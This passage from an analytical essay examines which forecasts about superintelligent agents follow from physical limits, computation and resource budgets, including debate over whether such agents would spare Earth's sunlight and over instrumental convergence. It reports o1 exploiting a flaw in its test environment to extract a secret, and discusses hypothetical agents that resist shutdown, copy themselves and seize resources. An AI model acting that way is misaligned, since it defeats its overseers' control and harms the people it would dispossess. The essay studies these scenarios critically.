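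This method of control keeps a chaotic system on a path that it already contains, which may not be the path the controller wants. *Targetability of chaotic sets with small parameter perturbations* (2010) notes that researchers had seldom studied whether small adjustments can always bring a chaotic system to a chosen state. Commenters on a forum copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* pointed out that control is lost once the adjustments stop. They added that opponents with faster reactions could cancel a small push, or could make themselves unpredictable by basing their choices on random numbers.

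An agent competing with others only needs to do better than they do. If the best human pinball player never got tired or distracted, she would win nearly every tournament, even if she couldn't predict any more bounces than her rivals. A small advantage is often enough because it accumulates. An agent with a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 independent even-money bets has about a 98% chance of finishing ahead.

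The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that a superintelligence would have only a small advantage where it matters most, in pursuing long-term goals. They think detailed prediction helps with short-term goals, while long-term goals depend more on rules of thumb, so people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. They cite Swedish data showing that doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) finds their conclusion unlikely, even though it generally favours the argument from chaos. Chief executives may need charisma as well as cognitive ability, and a smaller advantage would still be some advantage. The data also cover only the human range of ability, so they don't show what happens far above it.

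### Which forecasts chaos rules out

A forecaster can reject one kind of story that AI Impacts criticises. In it, a boxed AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, and a chain of events that no human could follow then leads to factories capable of killing everyone. Somewhere along that chain, the outcome will depend on something chaotic, and the AI has no chance to correct it. A forecaster can also reject the claim that an agent will know the weather in Paris on a given afternoon next year, because weather is also chaotic.

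Whether these limits rule out a forecast depends on whether the agent can check its results and correct course along the way. They don't rule out the forecast that an agent will talk many people into something over several months. A salesman doesn't need to know a customer's exact words in advance, because he can watch how the customer reacts and change his approach. The same is true of forecasts that an agent will keep a fusion plasma stable or win a long war, though these may be wrong for other reasons.

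By this test, chaos barely weakens the earlier forecast that a singleton will, within twenty years of becoming one, draw more power than humanity drew in 2026. The agent needs to know the average sunshine at a solar farm, which is in the records, but not when each cloud will pass over.

### Theorems and conjectures about computation

Some calculations are impossible even for an agent with perfect measurements. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a checker could do this, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The checker would therefore be wrong about this program. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. Rice's theorem extends the result to any property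 of what programs compute, provided that some programs have it and others don't.

Undecidability is a hard constraint, but it rules out less than people often think. A superintelligent agent will never have a method that correctly sorts all possible programs, including all its possible successors, into safe and unsafe. It can still prove that many particular programs are safe and choose to run only those. The undecidability theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A program on a real computer must either stop or return to an earlier state, so it is possible in principle to determine whether it is safe. But a single gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of eight billion possible states, so in practice this could take too long.

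Other theorems set a minimum on the number of steps a task takes. There are n! ways to order n items, and comparing two items can at best halve the number of orders still possible, so sorting needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. For a million items, that is about 18.5 million comparisons, no matter how intelligent the agent is. This lower bound is as certain as Turing's theorem, but it covers only methods that work by comparing pairs. Placing numbered cards into numbered slots, for example, sorts them without comparing any pairs. Every lower bound depends on which steps it allows, so a forecaster has to ask whether the agent is limited to those steps.

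Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, a limit written as P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. P ≠ NP is a reasonable default assumption, since decades of work have produced no fast method for the hardest problems in NP, but it isn't a hard constraint because nobody has proved it.

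A forecast that a superintelligent agent couldn't break our encryption has even less support. Public-key encryption needs certain problems to be hard in nearly every case, which P ≠ NP wouldn't guarantee. Physics does rule out trying every 256-bit key. Even if testing each key required erasing only one bit, testing them all at Landauer's limit would take the Sun's entire output for about 10³⁰ seconds, roughly two trillion times the age of the universe. But this doesn't rule out the agent finding a better method.

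*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys several dozen results and marks which have proofs, which is useful because writers on AI often treat theorems and conjectures as equally strong. Turing's and Rice's results have proofs, but the claim that advanced AI can't be explained to people does not. The claim that nobody can control advanced AI is proved only "under degenerate conditions". Brcic and Yampolskiy also question the definition of "superhuman" in Yampolskiy's own argument that nobody can predict a smarter agent.

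### Hard in the worst case

If P ≠ NP, no method can quickly find the shortest route through every possible list of cities. This limit concerns the hardest lists, and a delivery company's addresses aren't chosen to make the problem hard. In 2006 a team of mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists.

An agent can also often manage without the best answer. To plan a route through every city on a flat map, it can use methods that guarantee a length within 1% of the shortest, in a time that grows only moderately with the number of cities. But some problems are hard even to approximate. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can reliably come close to the size of the largest group of people in a network who all know one another. To use a hardness result, a forecaster therefore has to show that the agent faces the hard cases and that an approximate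 answer wouldn't be enough.

A hardness theorem about a game may put little limit on how well an agent can actually play it. Mathematicians have proved that perfect play in chess on an n × n board takes time that grows exponentially with n. The theorem doesn't apply to the ordinary board, whose size is fixed, and computers beat every human on that board without playing perfectly.

The "no free lunch" theorems are easy to misapply in a similar way. Brcic and Yampolskiy explain that, according to these theorems, all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. Intelligence would then be useless, but the actual world has regularities, and a method that exploits them does better than one that doesn't.

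### What human failure shows

The fact that nobody has done something does not prove that it is impossible. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of numbers, called matrices, with 49 multiplications. For 56 years nobody found a method for complex numbers that needed fewer and still worked on larger matrices block by block. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve programs, found one that needs 48. Other researchers have checked the result by multiplying out the formulas.

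In January 2026, people used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's Aristotle system to settle problem 728 on the standard list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the result, but people still had to judge whether the formal statement matched the question Erdős meant to ask. Few experts had worked hard on this problem, so the proof is weaker evidence than the matrix result.

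At least one such claim failed when checked. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that the model had found solutions in papers that were already published. The two checked results still show that people can fail to solve a problem for a long time even when no theorem rules out a solution. A forecaster who cites such a failure as a limit should be able to name the theorem behind it, or treat it as a soft constraint.

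### Whether science must wait for experiments

Many people expect slow experiments to hold back even a superintelligent agent. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, gives this expectation a mathematical form. He starts from Bostrom's model, in which intelligence I grows at the rate

dI/dt = O/R

where O is the effort that goes into improving it and R is its resistance to improvement. If O rises in proportion to I while R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R rises in proportion too, growth settles down to a steady rate.

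Benthall then asks what would make an agent better at prediction. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D is

P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D)

An agent can do this calculation more accurately only until it is exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its starting beliefs P(H) intelligently without evidence. That leaves better data, which it has to get from the world. Benthall concludes that self-improvement alone won't produce an explosion of intelligence, though he admits the argument isn't decisive.

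The formula shows why some experiments are unavoidable. If two theories give the same probability to all recorded data, P(D|H) is the same for both, and no amount of thought about that data can distinguish between them. The agent has to measure something for which they predict different results. But we can't tell from the formula how often an agent would be in this position, and Benthall lists the difficulty of getting better data as "unknown".

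In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala reviewed research on human expertise and found that existing material can supply much of the feedback that learning requires. Serious chess players, for example, spend more time studying published games than playing live opponents. They guess the grandmaster's next move and then look it up. The Go program AlphaGo learned from human games and from playing against itself. Self-play worked because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. No computer can simulate people that way, but Sotala pointed out that an AI could test its predictions about them against the enormous record of human conversation online. He thought an AI could master mathematics and software security with little outside interaction, while physics would probably need new experiments.

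Sotala's review dates from 2017, before large language models learned a great deal from recorded text alone. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, supports both sides of the argument. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, far more than laboratories could have measured, but it learned to do this from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. Better inference made those experiments much more useful but still depended on them.

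Some delays would remain even if thinking took no time. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* observed that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may need a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. Suppose a research programme takes ten years, six for thought and four for experiments. An agent that thinks instantly would finish in four years, only 2.5 times as fast. To do better, it must shorten the experiments. If they consist of four one-year trials that people ran in sequence for lack of staff, the agent can run them side by side and finish in one year. It can't do that if each trial's design depends on the previous trial's result, unless it can infer that result some other way.

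The need for experiments is therefore a soft constraint, and its strength varies by project. It should hardly delay the singleton that wants more power than humanity drew in 2026, because people have already tested solar panels and fission reactors thoroughly. It could delay an agent whose plan needs a new alloy that lasts thirty years inside a fusion reactor. The agent could speed up the test with more intense radiation, but it would have to find out whether this does the same damage as thirty years at the normal intensity.

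## Assuming scarce resources and drawing up the agent's budget

Physical law limits what a superintelligent agent can have, but a limit changes the agent's behavior only if the agent would otherwise exceed it. The Atlantic holds a finite amount of water, yet a child who fills a bucket from it leaves no one short, because there is enough for every use. A resource is scarce only if its supply is finite and the competing uses together require more than that supply.

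The Sun's output is finite, but this makes no difference to an agent that only wants to keep a one-kilowatt computer running. An agent that wants both computers and spacecraft, and could always use more of each, has to give up some of one to get more of the other. It faces this trade-off even if no money changes hands. Some useful things never become scarce. For example, once the agent has proved a theorem, it can use the result as often as it likes.

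A budget lists the resources the agent can reach in a given period, the uses that compete for them, and how much of each use a unit of resource buys. Take the forecast that a singleton will draw more than humanity's 2 × 10¹³ watts within twenty years. Suppose it starts with a gigawatt of solar power, and a new panel needs a year to produce as much energy as its manufacture used. If the agent puts a share s of its power into making panels, it reaches humanity's level after

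t = ln(20,000) / s years

This is about 10 years if the agent spends all its power on panels, and just under 20 if it spends half and computes with the rest. If it spends only a third, it needs 30 years and the forecast fails, although no physical law or missing knowledge stands in the way. (The sum assumes that energy is the only scarce input.)

### When an agent would have enough

An agent has enough of a resource when one more unit would not help it get more of what it wants. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) applies this definition to Bostrom's example of a machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A machine stronger than everyone else takes everything if it would still gain from the last unit of the world's resources, but leaves some for people if it has enough before then.

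With present technology, the paperclip machine would leave many resources unused, such as seawater, because it can't make paperclips out of them. But it could research ways to use them, and Gans calculates that it would keep investing until another unit spent on research brought in only one more unit of usable resources. A forecaster therefore can't assume that an agent will ignore a resource just because the agent can't use it today.

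A limited goal, such as making a million paperclips, seems safer, and an agent with such a goal can stop if it has even a slight reason not to continue. Bostrom objected that the agent could never be quite certain that it had counted correctly, so it might go on counting forever. Suppose each recount cuts the remaining chance of an error by 90%. An agent that cares only about its goal has no reason to stop, because recounting uses up nothing it values. But if it valued the resources for one recount at even 10⁻³⁰ of the value of its goal, it would stop after about thirty recounts.

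Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, gives several reasons to expect agents that never have enough resources. If OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. An easygoing agent might also build a more ambitious one to do its work. He also points to o1, an OpenAI model that took a computer-security test in 2024. The program it was meant to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the testing system, started a new copy of the program, and had the copy print the secret text o1 was looking for.

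The story shows that o1 was persistent, but not that it would never have enough, because its task was finished once it had the text. Yudkowsky also cites the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn, and claims that an equally strong program that gave up some pawns would be no simpler to build. In a forum discussion of his argument, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a commenter answered with the example of HexHex, which plays the board game Hex. Its developers trained it only to maximise its chance of winning, and once it is sure to win, it often doesn't take the quickest route. When they tried penalising long wins, this either had no effect or made it play worse. Whether a strong agent stops early depends on how its goal defines success.

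### What a budget predicts about random buyers

A budget limits even an agent that makes no sensible choices. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker imagined shoppers who spend their money at random. Suppose each has 100 to spend on two goods, one of which costs 1 per unit, and every way of dividing the money is equally likely. Some shoppers will buy 3 units of that good and some 97, but the average will be 50. If its price rises to 2, they will still spend 50 on it on average but get only 25 units, so purchases fall even though no shopper pays attention to the price.

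Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, shows that the divisions don't have to be equally likely. If shoppers have an income I and spend an average share a of it on a good with price p, they buy on average

x = aI/p

With an average share of 20%, purchases fall from 20 units to 10. The formula assumes that the higher price doesn't change the share. In Becker's example, average purchases couldn't rise even if the share changed, because a shopper with 100 can buy at most 50 units at a price of 2. Average purchases also fall, from about 33 units to about 17, if shoppers don't have to spend everything and are equally likely to pick any basket they can afford.

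*The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) explains another case Becker considered, in which shoppers stick to their habits. Suppose both goods cost 1 at first. When the price of one rises to 2, the shoppers' incomes rise to 150, so that they can still afford 50 units of each. Anyone who used to buy 50 units or fewer of the more expensive good can keep buying the same amounts of both. Anyone who bought more than 75 has to cut back, because 75 units now cost the whole 150. Average purchases of that good fall because some shoppers can no longer afford their habits.

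Becker concluded that households behave "as if" they were irrational just as much as "as if" they were rational (quoted on the website Fresh Economic Thinking). *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used his random shopper as the alternative to rational choice. The same comparison can help us judge forecasts about AI. If an agent builds fewer spacecraft after they become more expensive, we learn nothing about its intelligence, because an agent that chose at random would do the same on average.

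A forecast about one agent can't rely on averages in this way. A single random shopper who chooses again after the price doubles has a one in four chance of buying more than before. According to Econlib, Becker's argument also works only when a constraint directly changes what the agent can choose. For example, an agent threatened with retaliation next year is still able to attack today. To predict that the threat will deter it, a forecaster has to assume that the agent looks ahead and cares about the consequences.

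The source of the budget also matters. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) traces Becker's result to the institutions of capitalism, under which shoppers can't spend more than they have and firms that keep losing money close. A superintelligent agent might get around a limit on money by borrowing, stealing or counterfeiting, but it can't get around the conservation of energy. A forecaster should therefore draw up the agent's budget in joules and kilograms wherever possible. If an agent divides a fixed stock of energy at random between computing and spacecraft, and the energy needed to build a spacecraft doubles, it will on average build half as many.

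### Traders with no intelligence

Becker took prices as given, and the economist Israel Kirzner objected that random shoppers couldn't explain how prices reach the right level. Gode and Sunder (1993) tested this in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* by replacing the people in a market experiment with programs that made random offers. Tubaro (2009) describes the design in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* The experimenters gave each buyer a private value for each unit of a good, and each seller a private cost. Traders could make or accept offers at any time, and only the highest bid and lowest asking price counted.

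Some programs chose prices at random within a fixed range. Others did the same but couldn't buy above their value or sell below their cost. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the gains the traders made divided by the largest gains possible. The restricted programs came close to 100% efficiency, while the unrestricted programs had low efficiency and their prices jumped wildly.

Tubaro uses a small market to show why the restriction isn't enough by itself. Five buyers value one unit each at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The traders get the largest total gain, 15, if the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 1, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 3, and the buyer at 6 with the seller at 5. But the buyer at 10 could trade with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on. Nobody would trade at a loss, but the total gain would be only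 5, or 33% efficiency. The auction makes this less likely, because buyers with high values tend to make the highest bids and so find partners first.

Cliff and Bruten objected in *Zero is Not Enough* that the average price among such traders can be far from the theoretical price when supply and demand are asymmetric. Suppose a few buyers value a good at 100 and many sellers can each supply it for 50. Competition between sellers should push the price down to 50. Random traders never sell for less than 50 but sometimes trade at 70 or 90, so their average price stays too high.

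Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, deny that the restriction on Gode and Sunder's programs was a budget. A budget stops a buyer from spending more money than she has. The programs couldn't pay more than the good was worth to them, and no market could enforce this, because only the buyer knows what the good is worth to her. Gjerstad and Shachat also found that the programs' prices never settled down. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the programs and 1.70 for people.

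This objection is right, and it limits what a forecaster can predict from a budget alone. Becker's shoppers have no goals and still buy less of a good when its price rises, but a market is efficient only if its traders at least refuse to make themselves worse off. To predict that an agent will use its resources well or turn down a bad bargain, a forecaster has to assume that some outcomes are worse for the agent than others.

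### The price of Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky wrote his 2024 argument against a common reassurance, that the solar system is so big that superintelligences would leave Earth alone. He imagines an agent that encloses the Sun with energy collectors and asks what it would cost to leave a hole so that sunlight still reaches Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disk of radius R = 6.4 × 10⁶ metres at a distance d = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. It therefore catches

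πR² / 4πd² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the Sun's output. This comes to about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77. Arnault has about $170 billion, so $77 is the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. He could easily afford it, but he won't send it to a stranger who asks. Similarly, an agent with no interest in anything on Earth would be slightly worse off for leaving the hole and would get nothing in return.

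Several commenters replied that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for others would have been right. But he gave it to causes he chose. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault spent his whole fortune $77 at a time, he would pay for fewer than three billion things, and there are far more possible things than that. A commenter thought a fairer comparison was a man whose small company earned $77 a year before Arnault took it over, and who now asks him for a pension of $77 a year so that he doesn't starve. Most people would expect Arnault to agree. The budget and the price are the same in both stories, but the predictions differ because we imagine Arnault caring about the man and not about the stranger.

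Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, and writes that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Scarcity means that sparing Earth uses resources the agent could put to other ends, but it doesn't make the agent refuse to spare it. The refusal comes from the assumption that the agent's final goals give no weight to people, or to anything else that needs a sunlit Earth. Yudkowsky defends that assumption elsewhere. His argument here does refute the claim that Earth is safe merely because sparing it would take a small share of the agent's resources.

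### Buying the sunlight

People could perhaps offer the agent something in exchange. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

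Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries both gain more from trading than from leaving each other alone, but one might gain even more by taking the other's land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but many were slaughtered because their work was worth less than their hay. Likewise, an agent would gain by leaving Earth's sunlight to people only if it got more from what they made with that sunlight than it could make with the sunlight itself, which Yudkowsky thinks would be odd.

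One commenter replied that war usually uses up more resources than trade, even between very unequal parties. Billionaires pay their workers far more than $77, and some countries with hardly any army have not been invaded. Others answered that these examples depend on laws, on expensive skilled labour, and on weapons that can inflict heavy losses on an invader, and that a superintelligent agent might face none of these. They disagree about how many resources it takes to seize something, which the sunlight figure doesn't include.

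It helps to write the agent's choice as a sum. Let V be what the agent would gain by using Earth's resources itself, T what people could pay it to leave them alone, C what it would cost to take them, and H the value it places on people keeping them. The agent spares Earth if

H + T + C > V

Ricardo's law gives a reason to think T is greater than zero. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that H is zero and that T and C are too small to matter.

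### An agent that cares slightly

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a superintelligence might care a little about what happens to people, and another researcher, Carl Shulman, broadly agrees. This provides a reply to Yudkowsky. If V is only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the agent's income, H can be tiny and still exceed V. An agent that cared about humanity one billionth as much as about everything else it could do with the Sun would leave the hole.

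An agent that spent a billionth of the Sun's output on people could keep Earth as sunlit as it is now, but a trillionth would be too little. A trillionth is 3.8 × 10¹⁴ watts, which is about 1/450 of the sunlight Earth receives but nineteen times the power humanity uses at present. Yudkowsky notes that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everybody. Keeping people alive therefore takes far less energy than keeping Earth as it is, so an agent that cared this little might house people in artificial habitats and let Earth go dark.

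Commenters in the forum discussion raised other difficulties. An agent willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival won't save them if the habitat they need costs more. It may also care about a distorted version of what people want, such as tiny molecular smiles. And if it has picked up a trillionth of human kindness, it might also have picked up a trillionth of human cruelty. A forecaster who assumes the agent cares slightly about people therefore has to specify what it cares about, because this affects the forecast more than how much it cares.

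Because Earth's sunlight is such a small share of the agent's income, remote possibilities could also affect whether it spares Earth. One commenter suggested that an agent would surely put the chance that it is in a simulation testing whether it spares its creators at more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. It might then leave the hole just in case. But other remote possibilities count against sparing Earth. If there were one chance in a million that the people it spared would someday reduce its income by 1%, for instance by building a rival, the expected loss would be 10⁻⁸ of its income, more than twenty times the share it would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight. When the stakes are this small, almost any guess can change the conclusion, so such arguments don't support a confident forecast in either direction.

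### Costs missing from the sunlight figure

The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ covers only light, and a hole in the shell wouldn't be enough to keep Earth habitable. If the shell lies between the Sun and Earth's orbit, its waste heat would reach Earth as infrared, about as much as Earth now receives in sunlight. With sunlight also coming through the hole, the heat reaching Earth would roughly double, which would warm the planet by about 50°C if nothing else changed. The agent would have to use some further resources to shade Earth or direct the infrared elsewhere.

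Matter may cost far more than light. Even a thin shell could use up a planet's worth of material, so an agent might want the Earth itself. What it gives up by leaving Earth intact depends on where else it can get material:

| What the agent leaves alone | Earth's share of the supply | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight falling on Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| Earth's matter, if the agent can mine the Sun and all the planets | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | $510,000 |
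| Earth's matter, if it can mine all the planets | 0.2% | $380 million |
| Earth's matter, if it can mine only the four rocky planets | 51% | $86 billion |

*On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. An agent that could mine the Sun would lose very little by sparing our planet. But it might take the Sun apart, and then leaving a hole in a shell around the Sun would not keep Earth lit. The agent would have to leave the Sun shining or light Earth some other way. An agent that could mine only rock would give up half its supply by sparing Earth, so slight concern for people wouldn't be enough to make it do so.

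Delay can also reduce the resources available to an agent. Earth already has mines, factories and power stations, so an agent that had to build its first industry elsewhere might start later. The delay matters most to an agent that wants to settle as much of the universe as it can. Because space is expanding, even light leaving now can never reach regions currently more than about 16 billion light-years away. Each year of waiting reduces that distance by about a light-year, and the volume within reach by about 2 parts in 10 billion.

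A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's comparison uses the Sun as the agent's whole budget, and that the reachable universe would be a better choice. Earth's sunlight would then be a fraction perhaps 10²⁰ times smaller, about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of the total. But leaving one second later would lose the agent about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of that budget, around a trillion times as much as giving up Earth's sunlight forever. A forecaster who calls one loss small has to measure every loss against the same budget.

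### When power over others is costly

Stories about a superintelligence taking everything usually assume that taking is free. Gans starts from a model with this assumption, the "jungle economy" of Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which a stronger agent can simply take the possessions of a weaker one. He then makes strength something the agent has to pay for. People are ranked by strength s, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and those at strength s hold resources f(s). Reaching strength y costs the agent c(y), and lets it take everything from everyone weaker. It chooses y to get the most out of

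∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

The agent takes everything if each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, so that f(s) is always greater than the slope of c(s). Suppose resources are spread evenly, with f(s) = 1, and reaching strength s uses c(s) = s². The agent does best to stop at s = ½, where it takes half of all resources, uses a quarter of the total to gain strength, and keeps the other quarter. At s = 1 it would take everything but have nothing left. If reaching strength s used only 0.4s², the agent would take everything and keep 60%.

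Earth's safety depends on how little it is worth in the sunlight argument, but in Gans's model it depends on how many resources an agent would need to overpower the people who hold it. An agent might therefore leave well-defended people alone even if it cared nothing for them. But the agent in his model has to build its strength from what it takes from people. A real agent could first use resources that nobody owns, such as asteroids or sunlight in empty space. Overpowering humanity might then take only a small part of its budget.

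Gans then argues that a paperclip machine might choose to stay weak. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining more power requires an AI whose goal is power. Such an AI would become stronger than the paperclip machine and take its resources too, leaving it with no paperclips, so the machine never switches it on. The machine has the same problem controlling a stronger AI that people have. It can safely switch on AIs that only do research, because they don't gain power over it. Gans concludes that the machine would get all its resources through voluntary trade, and that people would be no worse off for its existence.

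The argument fails if an agent can improve itself without changing its goals. Gans says he can't rule this out, and he presents his conditions as something for AI researchers to examine. A superintelligent agent might well be better than we are at giving its successors the goals it wants. The argument also applies only to agents that would lose by switching on an AI that seeks power, and it doesn't rule out a person building one directly.

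Even if all his assumptions hold, people could still end up worse off by losing sunlight. A paperclip machine that never took anything from anyone could use its research to build collectors in empty space. Nobody owns the light that passes through there on its way to Earth, so the machine could block it without overpowering anybody.

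## What must be assumed about the agent's goals

In the sunlight argument, Yudkowsky could draw a prediction from scarcity only because he assumed that the agent's goals give no weight to people. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that a much weaker assumption is usually enough. They claim that almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake, would lead a capable agent to protect itself and gather resources. Survival and resources would then be instrumental goals, pursued because they help the agent achieve its final goal. Bostrom called this claim the instrumental convergence thesis.

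Omohundro's 2008 paper on AI drives begins with the claim that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do this without being programmed to, because it can't win games while switched off and more computers would help it win more of them. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes Omohundro's description of such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

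Bostrom's list of convergent goals contains survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence. If both are right, a forecaster can't work out what a superintelligent agent ultimately wants, but can still predict much of what it will do.

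### Seven premises

The argument from limited resources to self-preservation and resource acquisition needs at least these premises:

1. An agent needs energy and matter to change anything, and it can't act once it has stopped running. (Hard constraint)
2. The energy and matter it can reach in a given period are finite. (Hard constraint)
3. It chooses its actions for their expected effect on a final goal. (Assumption about goals)
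4. More resources, or more time running, would still help it achieve that goal. (Assumption about goals)
5. Nothing else it values outweighs this gain, including its time, the risk of failure, and the welfare of anyone it would harm. (Assumption about goals, and partly about the budget)
6. Its goal stays the same for as long as the forecast runs. (Assumption about goals)
7. Premises 3 to 6 are true of most of the goals that the agent might turn out to have. (Assumption about where its goals come from)

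Only the first two are constraints. A forecaster who writes that an agent will gather resources "because resources are scarce" leaves out most of the argument.

The fourth premise fails for some ordinary goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or invent new technology would delay the milk.

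People often skip the fifth premise because they assume that if something would be useful to an agent, the agent will try to get it. Gallow observes that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might well fail. Some have replied that a superintelligence could get such things at little cost. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low has already assumed something about the agent's desires. That's a little too strong, because the energy needed to build a power station doesn't depend on anybody's desires, although what the agent gives up by using that energy does.

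The sixth premise is also disputed. *The Veto Variable* and Gallow both accept that an agent has some reason to keep its goals, since a future self with different goals won't work for the present ones. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning first needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

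### Omohundro's argument as a prediction

Armstrong and colleagues examined Omohundro's paper in 2014 as one of five famous predictions. They classified it under "issues and metastatements", which covers general claims about AI designs, rather than under timelines, scenarios or plans. They classified its methods as philosophical argument and expert judgement. They also noticed that Omohundro had used the outside view without stating it. In the outside view, a forecaster groups cases together and expects them to behave alike. Omohundro grouped together all agents that maximise a utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is).

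Armstrong and colleagues split Omohundro's thesis into two claims. The weak claim is that an AI of a generic design could end up with the drives he describes, and they judged it almost certainly true. At each step of Omohundro's story, the machine gets better at what its makers built it to do, so nothing in its original programming prevents that step. The strong claim is that such an AI very likely would end up with these drives. They found that this claim needs further assumptions, which Omohundro's paper didn't support with evidence.

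If an AI could have any motivation that a human has, the strong claim implies that people should show the same drives, but many don't. Many turn down high-powered careers, and some avoid becoming more rational. The Puritan minister John Cotton, for instance, warned that learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan. The strong claim is therefore true only if superintelligent agents would have different motives from a large part of humanity, or if people without the drives would develop them if they became superintelligent.

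Readers of the forum version, *AI prediction case study 5*, thought this test unfair. They argued that people live short lives, lose some of their ability by 40 or 50, and discount the future heavily, so continual self-improvement may not be worthwhile for them. Someone who gives up a little rationality for pleasure is trading a means for an end. One reader compared the test to claiming that people don't earn money to buy things they want, because they spend it on trips to Tahiti. The readers are right that these examples don't refute Omohundro, but their defence shows why his argument predicts so little by itself. If it is compatible with both someone who saves every penny and someone who spends it all in Tahiti, we have to know what a person wants before we can say how much they will save.

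Omohundro also expected AIs to turn themselves into expected-utility maximisers, agents that always choose the action with the best average result by their own scoring. He relied on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that other agents can exploit anyone whose choices don't fit this pattern. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader can charge it a penny for each swap, and after three swaps it has what it started with and is three pennies poorer.

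Armstrong and colleagues gave several reasons why an agent might not change itself to avoid being exploited. Exact maximisation takes too much computing. An agent that doesn't fully understand its own values could permanently lose some of them by writing down an incomplete list and maximising that. People, who violate the theorem's conditions all the time, lose money on extended warranties but don't let the same trader exploit them repeatedly. The pressure to change would be greatest among fierce competitors, who would look for every weakness.

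We must also assume that realistic AIs have goals similar enough for general claims to cover almost all of them, perhaps because their goals are all simpler than human morality. Another assumption is that their drives are so strong that they would sacrifice anything else to satisfy them. Armstrong and colleagues thought it plausible that most agents would tend towards gaining more power and resources, but called it "plausible but unproven" that they would sacrifice human lives to do so.

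Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless placed the burden of proof on the critics. People had repeatedly proposed easy ways to remove the danger, and each time the defenders had found a flaw. Armstrong and colleagues inferred that the next easy answer would probably be wrong too, and argued that nobody should accept it until others had examined it in public. Until then, designers would do well to keep the danger in mind.

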